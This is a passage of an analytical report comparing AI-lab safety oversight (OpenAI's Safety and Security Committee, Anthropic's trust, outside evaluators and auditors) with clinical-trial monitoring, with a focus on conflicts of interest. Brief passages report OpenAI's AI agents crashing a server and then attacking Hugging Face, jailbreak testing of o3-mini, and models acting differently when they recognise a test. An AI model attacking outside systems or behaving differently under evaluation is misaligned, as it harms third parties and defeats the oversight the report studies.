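| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors and the SSC consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | Which decisions count as safety and security |
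| 9 | The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's safety actions | The contract is not public |
| 10 | The SSC's chair is not a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors | Other SSC members can sit on both boards |
| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | The Foundation can change these powers if it first notifies the attorney general |
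| 14 | Within a year, a second director will sit only on the Foundation's board | That director need not join the SSC |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors will be independent | The company's board decides who is independent |
| 16 | The company will have conflict-of-interest policies, and only independent directors will run its audit, pay and nominations committees | The policies are not public |

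Paragraph 11 gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) more power than a clinical trial's data monitoring committee, which can only advise the sponsor. The SSC can stop a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's own framework.

Paragraph 8 applies only to safety and security, so its effect depends on who classifies a decision. Suppose managers want to launch a model a month early because a competitor is about to launch one. The company's directors can consider the shareholders' profits if the managers call the date a commercial matter, but not if the SSC calls it a safety matter.

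### The committee's record

The best evidence of how the SSC uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times it had asked for more data before its final review, which also held up the model. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, points out that the public does not know when or why the committee made these requests.

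The committee made two formal requests in about 20 months, and DMCs rarely intervene either. The NIH boards that the HHS Office of Inspector General studied advised stopping only seven trials, and none of those because the treatment was harming patients. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that cost the company little. In the earlier worked example, a short delay was in the shareholders' interest as well as the public's.

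GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, was a harder case. OpenAI began releasing it on September 3, 2026, so the SSC presumably approved it, or at least decided not to stop it. Any conditions the committee set do not seem to be public. It is also unclear whether the SSC asked OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra later that month or learned of the decision after managers had made it. In its November account of its safety reviews, OpenAI didn't say how often the committee looks at a model.

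The attack on Hugging Face raises the question of whether the SSC learns about problems in time. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test on June 27, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later, and the attack followed within a week. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier problems. The SSC has power over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have stepped in if it had known. OpenAI has since said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

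### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making models do what people intend. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate."

Christiano is willing to criticize OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of people losing control of AI in the very near term, with catastrophic results. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining the board, and that people should judge the company by behavior and results they could verify from outside.

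FDA would probably hesitate to accept a trial monitor with such strong views, but the case for including him on the SSC is stronger. Most of the managers and staff who prepare its evidence have a financial reason to favor release, so one sceptical member is more likely to balance the group than to bias it. He published his statement six days after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, so he probably had little or no part in the decision to release it.

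### Do the committee's members have OpenAI equity?

It is unclear whether any member of the SSC owns OpenAI equity or receives it as pay. The agreement with California does not forbid either.

A public prospectus would cover the SSC members who sit on both boards, but probably not Kolter or Christiano, who are directors of the Foundation only. Outsiders would therefore know least about these two members. Christiano may have received profit rights, because he was an employee when OpenAI began to grant them in 2019.

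The Foundation's annual tax return would fill part of this gap, because US charities must publicly report what they and related organizations pay their directors. But the returns usually appear many months after the year they cover, and they do not list the shares that directors own. If no SSC member owns or receives OpenAI equity, a short statement from OpenAI saying so would be quicker and more complete.

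### The Foundation's shares and warrant

Even if no member has any equity, the Foundation does. It held 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, when the reorganization closed in October 2025. OpenAI raised more money in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's share may have fallen to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion at the new price.

None of this money belongs to the directors, but if delaying a model reduced the company's value by 2%, as in the earlier example, the Foundation would lose $3.8 billion on paper. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, partly on curing diseases. A director who cares about that work might see a delay as a loss to patients. That motive is closer to a conflict of obligation than to greed, and might be harder to resist because it is respectable.

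The agreement seems to forbid such reasoning, because the Foundation is a stockholder and paragraph 8 requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests. But the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely regard the Foundation's grants as part of that mission. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a director was thinking of the mission or of the Foundation's financial interests.

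The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares, describing them only as "significant additional equity." Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better, and could bias the SSC's release decisions. The group opposed the reorganization and includes a former OpenAI employee.

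A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, and investors were valuing it at $1.25 trillion by November 2026, though part of that increase was money they had invested. If the share price has roughly doubled, it has to rise about another fivefold by 2040, or 12% a year. Holding one model back for two months would hardly change the chance of reaching that price.

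The warrant could matter more when directors choose how much risk to take over several years. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly raise the share price ninefold, while a fast one would have an even chance of raising it 14-fold or threefold. The Foundation's original $130 billion of shares would be worth $1,170 billion under the cautious strategy and an average of $1,105 billion under the fast one, so on the shares alone the Foundation would expect to be $65 billion better off with caution.

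Now suppose the warrant gives the Foundation one free share for every ten it already has. The warrant pays nothing under the cautious strategy, because the share price rises slightly less than tenfold. Under the fast strategy, it has a 50% chance of paying $182 billion, or $91 billion on average. The fast strategy is then worth $26 billion more on average.

The numbers are invented, and the real warrant may be much smaller or larger. But any reward that pays only above a high price has this effect, because its owner loses nothing extra if things go badly. The critics are therefore right about the direction of the incentive, although they probably overstate its effect on any single release.

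### Directors who do business with OpenAI

In September 2026, before Christiano joined, the Foundation's board had ten members. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer.
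- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer.
- Robin Vince runs BNY, a large US bank that is also a customer.

Trial rules treat ties like these as conflicts mainly when a monitor sells something to the sponsor, as a consultant does. The chief executive of a bank that uses ChatGPT is a customer instead. He might like a better model a month sooner, but getting it sooner would hardly affect the bank's profits. He might worry more about annoying an important supplier. Taylor's tie seems stronger, since Sierra's product depends on the quality of the models it uses.

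Of these six, only D'Angelo was on the SSC that OpenAI formed in September 2024. Poe also sells access to models from OpenAI's competitors, so a delay at OpenAI might cost D'Angelo little. In the FDA votes, advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias toward the sponsor.

Kolter, who chairs the SSC, has a tie that is not on this list. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security company, and in early 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with Gray Swan to test whether users could trick the o3-mini model into breaking its rules. A trial monitor whose company sold testing services to the sponsor would have to declare it, and NIAID would probably count the income as a conflict. It is unclear how much OpenAI paid or whether Kolter still owns part of Gray Swan. The contract may well be too small to affect his judgment, but outsiders cannot check.

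### One group of people on two boards

Until Christiano joined, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the Foundation's power to appoint and remove company directors was largely a power over its own directors. Christiano appears to be the second Foundation-only director that paragraph 14 required by late October 2026. If the other members from 2024 are still on the SSC, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

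These three have to switch between two sets of duties. They may consider shareholders' interests when they discuss a price rise as company directors, but they must ignore those interests when they discuss a model's safety. To help them do this, the agreement requires annual training, which the company's own chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers. The auditor experiments suggest that this training may not help much.

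Company directors also risk losing their seats if they annoy investors. Shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation held 22% of the shares and voted against a removal, about 86% of the other shares would have to support it, so this is a weak threat. Shareholders cannot remove members of the Foundation's board, and a director they removed from the company could still serve on the SSC.

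### Who gathers the committee's evidence

The SSC's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to work on its grants, and in September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization."

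OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) depends on the people it is supposed to check. A clinical trial's data monitoring committee has a statistician, preferably an independent one, but the SSC relies on OpenAI's managers and staff, many of whom own equity, to decide which tests to run and which results to highlight. Four or five part-time directors might notice a gap in a report, but they are unlikely to rerun a test themselves.

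If the committee lacks help, the Foundation could probably get it. Under paragraph 13 of the agreement, the company has to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. But staff on loan from the company would still own its shares. With a stake worth almost $200 billion, the Foundation could easily afford to hire a few experts of its own.

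The committee also needs employees who are willing to tell it about problems. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They said they had followed the company's norms and denied being the source of a press leak. This is one side of a dispute, and the company may have had good reasons to dismiss them. But if the remaining staff are frightened, the committee will hear less from them, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

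### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, about a year after he signed the agreement, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The suit also names the Foundation, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

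OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. But Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

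The claims in these reports concern public nuisance and unfair business practices, not a breach of the 2025 agreement. That may be because paragraph 8 is so hard to enforce. We could still learn about the SSC from the case, because a court can order both sides to hand over documents, which might include the committee's minutes.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. The trustees are "financially disinterested," according to Anthropic's prospectus, and are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T, which carries no right to dividends or any other money. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust therefore gains nothing when its company's share price rises.

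Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. This makes them more independent than most DMC members, who depend on the sponsor for their next appointment.

At least one trustee has resigned to avoid a conflict unrelated to shares. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, left in December 2023 because his work for the trust might have clashed with RAND's policy work. Christiano, also one of the first trustees, left in April 2024 to take a government job testing AI models, so he has now helped to oversee both companies.

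The amount trustees earn does not seem to be public. A fixed fee would be much like the one DMC members receive. A fee tied to Anthropic's profits or share price would defeat the purpose of the trust, but this is presumably ruled out because trustees are described as financially disinterested.

It is also unclear which interests the word "disinterested" rules out. The NIH institutes specify whether a monitor's consulting work, shares in competitors and relatives' interests count. For a trustee, shares in Alphabet might matter too, because it owns part of Anthropic. Now that Anthropic is listed, trustees may also own a little of it through index funds. The trust could sensibly exempt these holdings, as US ethics rules do for diversified funds.

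Trustees could also have a less obvious interest through charity. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate shares that were worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Trustees have included the heads of a global health charity and a policy research center, and organizations like these might apply for some of that money. If one did, the trustee who runs it would gain from a high share price without owning any shares. The trust could deal with this by requiring a trustee to step down before their organization accepts a founder's donation.

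### What the trustees can decide

The trustees can elect and remove the Class T directors, who will make up a majority of Anthropic's board, but the trustees do not vote on releases. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the trustees and the board received the company's decision and the underlying report before a release went ahead. The trustees could therefore see the evidence only after the company had decided. It is unclear whether later versions kept this step.

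Trustees who disagreed with the decision could complain or replace the directors who had accepted it. But finding a new director takes months, and a company can release a model in a day. The threat of being replaced might still make directors more careful with the next model.

The trustees have no shares, but the same isn't necessarily true of the Class T directors they elect. They have chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, among others. Listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in stock, so a Class T director may well have an interest in the share price that the trustees do not.

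The founders also have considerable power, because their special share lets them elect the directors outside Class T. In his commentary on the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If he is right, the people with the largest stakes in Anthropic could override the only people with no stake, though they would have to do it openly. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

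The balance could shift if founders leave. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident as Founders Keep*, if the group that holds the special share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. After that, Anthropic cancels both the founders' share and the special voting stock it issued to employees. The trustees would then have much more influence than they do now, but their successors would face pressure from ordinary shareholders instead.

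### Compared with a data monitoring committee

| | DMC | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own stake | Usually none, though some rules allow small holdings | Not public; some have business ties | None, according to Anthropic |
| Institution's stake | None | About 22% to 26% of the company, plus a warrant | None |
| Pay | Fixed fee from the sponsor or institute | Not public | Not public |
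| Access to data | Interim results, often by trial group | Briefings and company reports; can ask for more | Decision and report, under the 2024 policy |
| Power | Advises the sponsor | Can halt a release | Elects most of the board |
| Who picks new members | Sponsor or institute | Foundation's board | Existing trustees |

The LTBT comes closest to a DMC in financial independence, but its access to evidence is the least like a DMC's. Its trustees would pass the EMA's test, but they might fail NIAID's, which counts even an honorarium from the commercial sponsor.

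The SSC has better access and far more power, but its members would have more trouble meeting the trial rules. Most of the Foundation's wealth comes from the company's product, so the FDA would have good reason to treat the Foundation as part of the sponsor. If it did, the Foundation's directors could not form an independent DMC, regardless of what they personally owned. They would be more like the NIH staff who attended closed meetings about trials their own institutes funded, although the NIH did not own the drugs being tested.

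Reviewers need power and access to data as well as independence. A DMC can be purely advisory because a regulator usually reviews the drug afterwards, but regulators do not usually review frontier models in the United States. If Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer wrongly cleared a dangerous model, five trustees with no financial interest could do little to stop it that week. OpenAI's committee could stop such a model if someone told its members what the tests had found.

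## Are outside evaluators and auditors free of financial ties?

A board committee that depends on the company's staff for evidence could ask outsiders to check that evidence. An outside evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to make it help with a cyberattack. An auditor checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework or the law. Neither usually decides whether to release a model, but an unfavorable report could lead a board to delay the release.

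Outside evaluators and auditors do not work for the developer, so they avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. But the developer often chooses and pays them, and some used to work at an AI company and may still own its shares.

### The new laws and the White House accord

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

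California enacted two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, but nobody has to hire one. AB 1405 sets professional standards for AI auditors, who must register with the state from 2029. The full texts are in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

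The table covers the four texts. "Not mentioned" means that the audit provisions, or the accord's four commitments, contain no rule on the point.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | Auditor may have no financial interest in it | State agency to set criteria | Barred if likely to impair independence | Not mentioned |
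| Fees for other work | Not mentioned | State agency to set criteria | Barred if likely to impair independence | Not mentioned |
| Recent employment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 12-month gap if the job involved the subject of the audit | Not mentioned |
| Family interests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | General test only | Not mentioned |
| Who pays | Developer | Assessed company may, at market rates | Reasonable fee allowed; payer not specified | Not mentioned |
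| Pay that depends on the findings | Barred | Barred | General test only | Not mentioned |
| Who checks | Attorney general | State agency | State agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | Company's own board committee |
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | No |

None of the three laws will govern an audit before 2028. Until then, an outsider's independence depends mostly on voluntary promises and the evaluators' own policies.

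The accord has the least detail. The companies plan to meet to set standards and could add conflict rules then. But there is no common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can decide who counts as independent.

### Auditing firms and the people who work for them

The Illinois Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This rule is simpler than most of the trial rules, but the Act does not define a financial interest or set a minimum amount. A strict reading would exclude an auditing firm that owned a single Anthropic share, while a loose reading might allow a firm with a $50 million consulting contract from Anthropic, because a contract is not an investment.

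The ban also seems to apply to the firm, not to its individual staff. If an auditor's employee owned $2 million of Anthropic stock, the firm would have to list the conflict in its report, but the Act does not clearly keep that employee off the audit. A trial monitor with a comparable holding would far exceed NIAID's limit.

The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, although it can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and describe their conflicts of interest. If developers don't redact these disclosures, the public may learn more about the auditors' interests than it knows about those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

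Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to The X Radio. The maximum penalty is about 4% of what Anthropic's finance chief received from a single sale of shares in November. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the penalty.

California's AB 1405 was stricter as a bill than it is as a law. The 2025 version barred auditors from having any financial interest in the company except the audit fee, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final law bars only interests that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence. It also forbids job talks only during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to be lenient, and limits on share ownership would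 not remove it.

AB 1405 exempts accountants from its independence standards if they follow their profession's own rules. Those rules generally bar the people on an audit from directly owning any shares in the client, and they count a spouse's shares too. A licensed accountant could therefore face a stricter limit on shares than an AI specialist who registers under the same law.

SB 813 leaves most of the details to the state agency, which has until January 2028 to write them. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Many of those engineers will own equity, so people with a stake in the audits will help decide who is independent enough to conduct them. The law also makes an audit relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A developer could therefore look for a verifier likely to give it a clean report, even though it can't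 pay extra for that result.

### Who chooses and pays the outsider

Even when payment for favorable findings is banned, an evaluator's fee can create a stronger financial tie than a trial monitor's. An evaluation company may depend on a handful of developers for most of its revenue, while a professor on a monitoring committee earns a little from it on top of a salary.

Suppose an evaluation company makes $2 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 15 percentage points, it costs the company $1.5 million on average. In the earlier worked example, an individual with $5,000 of shares gained $85 from a release. A law that banned shareholdings but let the developer choose and pay the evaluator would leave the larger financial interest in place.

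There is good evidence that it matters who pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some plants at random. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

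The experiment changed several things at once, so the pool's share of the improvement is unknown. Pollution readings are also easier to check than judgments about AI models, because a second inspector can repeat a reading, while two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But random assignment rules out the explanation that dirtier plants picked worse auditors, a kind of selection problem that weakens the FDA voting studies.

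A New York bill, S10373, would make verifiers somewhat more independent of AI developers. According to the text published by Smith Moses, developers could choose their own verifier only until January 2029. They could not choose a verifier with a financial stake in them or tie its pay to the results.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators would have access much like an employee's. They could watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff, so they could see evidence that a board might never receive.

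Anthropic's first partner for outside evaluation is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. In the long term it would prefer government or pooled funding, and it acknowledges that the industry has no settled way to fund embedded evaluators. RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) adds that there are no agreed standards for these evaluators' access or reporting.

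Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to persuade businesses to use Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. A delay to the next Claude model could hold up some of that work. The evaluators may never meet the consultants who sell Claude, but their employer benefits from both the evaluations and the sales.

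*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluation organizations to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern these organizations, and that no payment should depend on the findings. The letter expects evaluators to disclose and mitigate other conflicts, but its minimum conditions for independence do not limit an evaluator's own shares.

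A client that provides a small share of a firm's revenue can still be very important to the partner who manages the account. Enron, a US energy company that later collapsed, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The case is a reason to doubt any claim by Accenture that its business with Anthropic is too small to be significant. If Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year, that would be 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion.

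Anthropic has a separate arrangement for its risk reports, in which it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. Under the safety policy it rewrote in February 2026, some of these reports go to outside reviewers, who are supposed to be free of major conflicts of interest. How strict this rule is depends on what the company considers major. By Hill.com's estimate, about half of Anthropic's staff have stakes worth more than $10 million, so a reviewer's $50,000 stake might look trivial to the people who choose the reviewers. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Evelyn Aswad (2026) questions more broadly whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

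Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have announced a limit on what embedded evaluators may own. A limit would also reduce the risk of insider trading, because the evaluators will see test results before investors do.

Embedded evaluators may also grow loyal to the people they work beside. They will spend months in the company's offices, a much closer tie than the imaginary ones in the auditor experiments. US bank regulators have long placed examiners in large banks, and their rules offer one precedent. Federal Reserve examiners generally cannot own bank shares, and for a year after leaving, a senior examiner cannot take paid work from a bank they recently oversaw. An AI developer could accept both rules in its contract with an evaluator without waiting for a new law.

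### METR and the government institutes

METR, a US nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. Anthropic is discussing a pilot with METR in which METR would use its own resources. However, METR has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This support does not depend on its findings, but a developer that disliked a report could refuse access to its next model, and METR could then do much less of its work.

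An evaluator that refuses a company's fees may still own its shares or have old friends there. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. These connections help explain why METR knows what to test, and there is no sign that they have softened its reports. But NIAID would look closely at similar links between a trial monitor and an investigator.

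The US government's evaluators, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are subject to federal ethics rules and to the criminal statute that covers FDA advisers, including its provisions on spouses and minor children. Small holdings in listed companies are exempt, generally up to $15,000 when the matter involves that company. A federal evaluator could therefore own 180 Anthropic shares at the $83 offer price and still test the company's models. OpenAI is unlisted, so the exemption would not cover any of its shares. Federal employees also generally step aside for a year from matters involving a former employer, unless their agency authorizes them to take part.

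The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its civil servants must declare any shareholdings that their official position could help them benefit from, including those of their immediate family. The department can tell them to sell the shares or manage the interest in some other way.

Governments pay the evaluators at public AI institutes, so a harsh report does not directly threaten their salaries. But a government can have an interest in a developer's success. The British department that runs the AI Security Institute has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to encourage the use of AI in public services.

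### The shortage of experts without ties

The main objection to strict rules is that few people both understand frontier models and have no connection to a developer. Much of the relevant knowledge is inside a few companies, so someone who has trained a large model has probably worked at one of them, received equity, and kept some of it.

Illinois lawmakers argued about who was qualified to audit AI companies. Senator John Curran said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then added qualifications after recommendations and requests from several groups, including Anthropic, so a company that will have to hire an auditor helped shape the rules on who can be one. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgments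 without national standards.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also allows for a shortage of evaluators. It asks developers to use independent outside evaluators for models that could cause large-scale harm. A developer can go without them if it searches early and still cannot find anyone suitable. This exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the incentive to look hard for them.

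Nobody seems to have counted how many people qualified to evaluate AI systems would fail a conflict-of-interest test, or how many of those would pass if they sold their shares. The shortage of evaluators without conflicts is probably worse than the shortage among trial monitors, because thousands of hospitals and universities train people who could monitor a trial, while only a few companies build frontier models.

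A former employee's conflict is also mainly with one developer. The Illinois ban covers only interests in the audited company, so a researcher with OpenAI shares could audit Anthropic. FDA's 2024 draft would exclude a trial monitor in the same position because it also covers interests in direct competitors. The researcher might be too strict with Anthropic, and Anthropic would hesitate to show its unreleased work to someone who profits from OpenAI's success.

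Former staff may have a grievance as well. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 know where to look for problems in its models, but OpenAI could easily attribute their criticism to the dismissals. Their evidence could still be useful to a panel whose members have no history with the company.

### Borrowing from trial practice

Trial rules offer some ways to widen the pool of reviewers without ignoring their conflicts of interest, such as a one-year cooling-off period. NIEHS generally applies one to consulting work, and AB 1405 applies one to some former employees.

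A cooling-off period does not remove equity, however. Suppose a researcher left Anthropic in August 2026 with 20,000 vested shares, worth $1.66 million at the offer price. A year later she could pass an employment test while still holding all of them. In the earlier worked example, she would gain about $28,000 on average from a release. The rule should require her to sell as well as wait. The lock-up on most Anthropic shares ends by mid-May 2027, so she would have time to sell within that year. Someone who left OpenAI might have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

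Small disclosed interests would be a reasonable exception. A person with $15,000 of shares, the federal limit for listed companies, would gain about $255 on average from a release in the same example. Merck paid the chair of the VIGOR board almost 20 times that amount for one day of consulting. If the board and the other evaluators knew about a $15,000 holding, the expertise lost by rejecting a good evaluator over it would outweigh the independence gained. Repeated contracts should not get the same exemption, since they can be worth far more.

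Evaluators could also work in panels of people from different fields, as trial monitors do. Most of the questions in a safety review can be answered without experience at an AI company. A virologist at a public laboratory can judge whether a model's instructions would help someone make a pathogen, and a bank's security team can judge whether an attack written by the model would work. A statistician can point out that a model that failed a dangerous task in all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 10%. An ethicist could ask who would be harmed if the panel were wrong.

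Audits would still need former developers to explain how a company trained a model, or whether the model might have behaved differently because it recognized the test. They could do this without a vote, as some trial monitors with conflicts of interest do. AB 1405 would allow this arrangement, because it requires an audit team to have the necessary knowledge "collectively". The voting members would need enough time and access to question the former developers properly, or those with financial ties would end up writing the conclusions.
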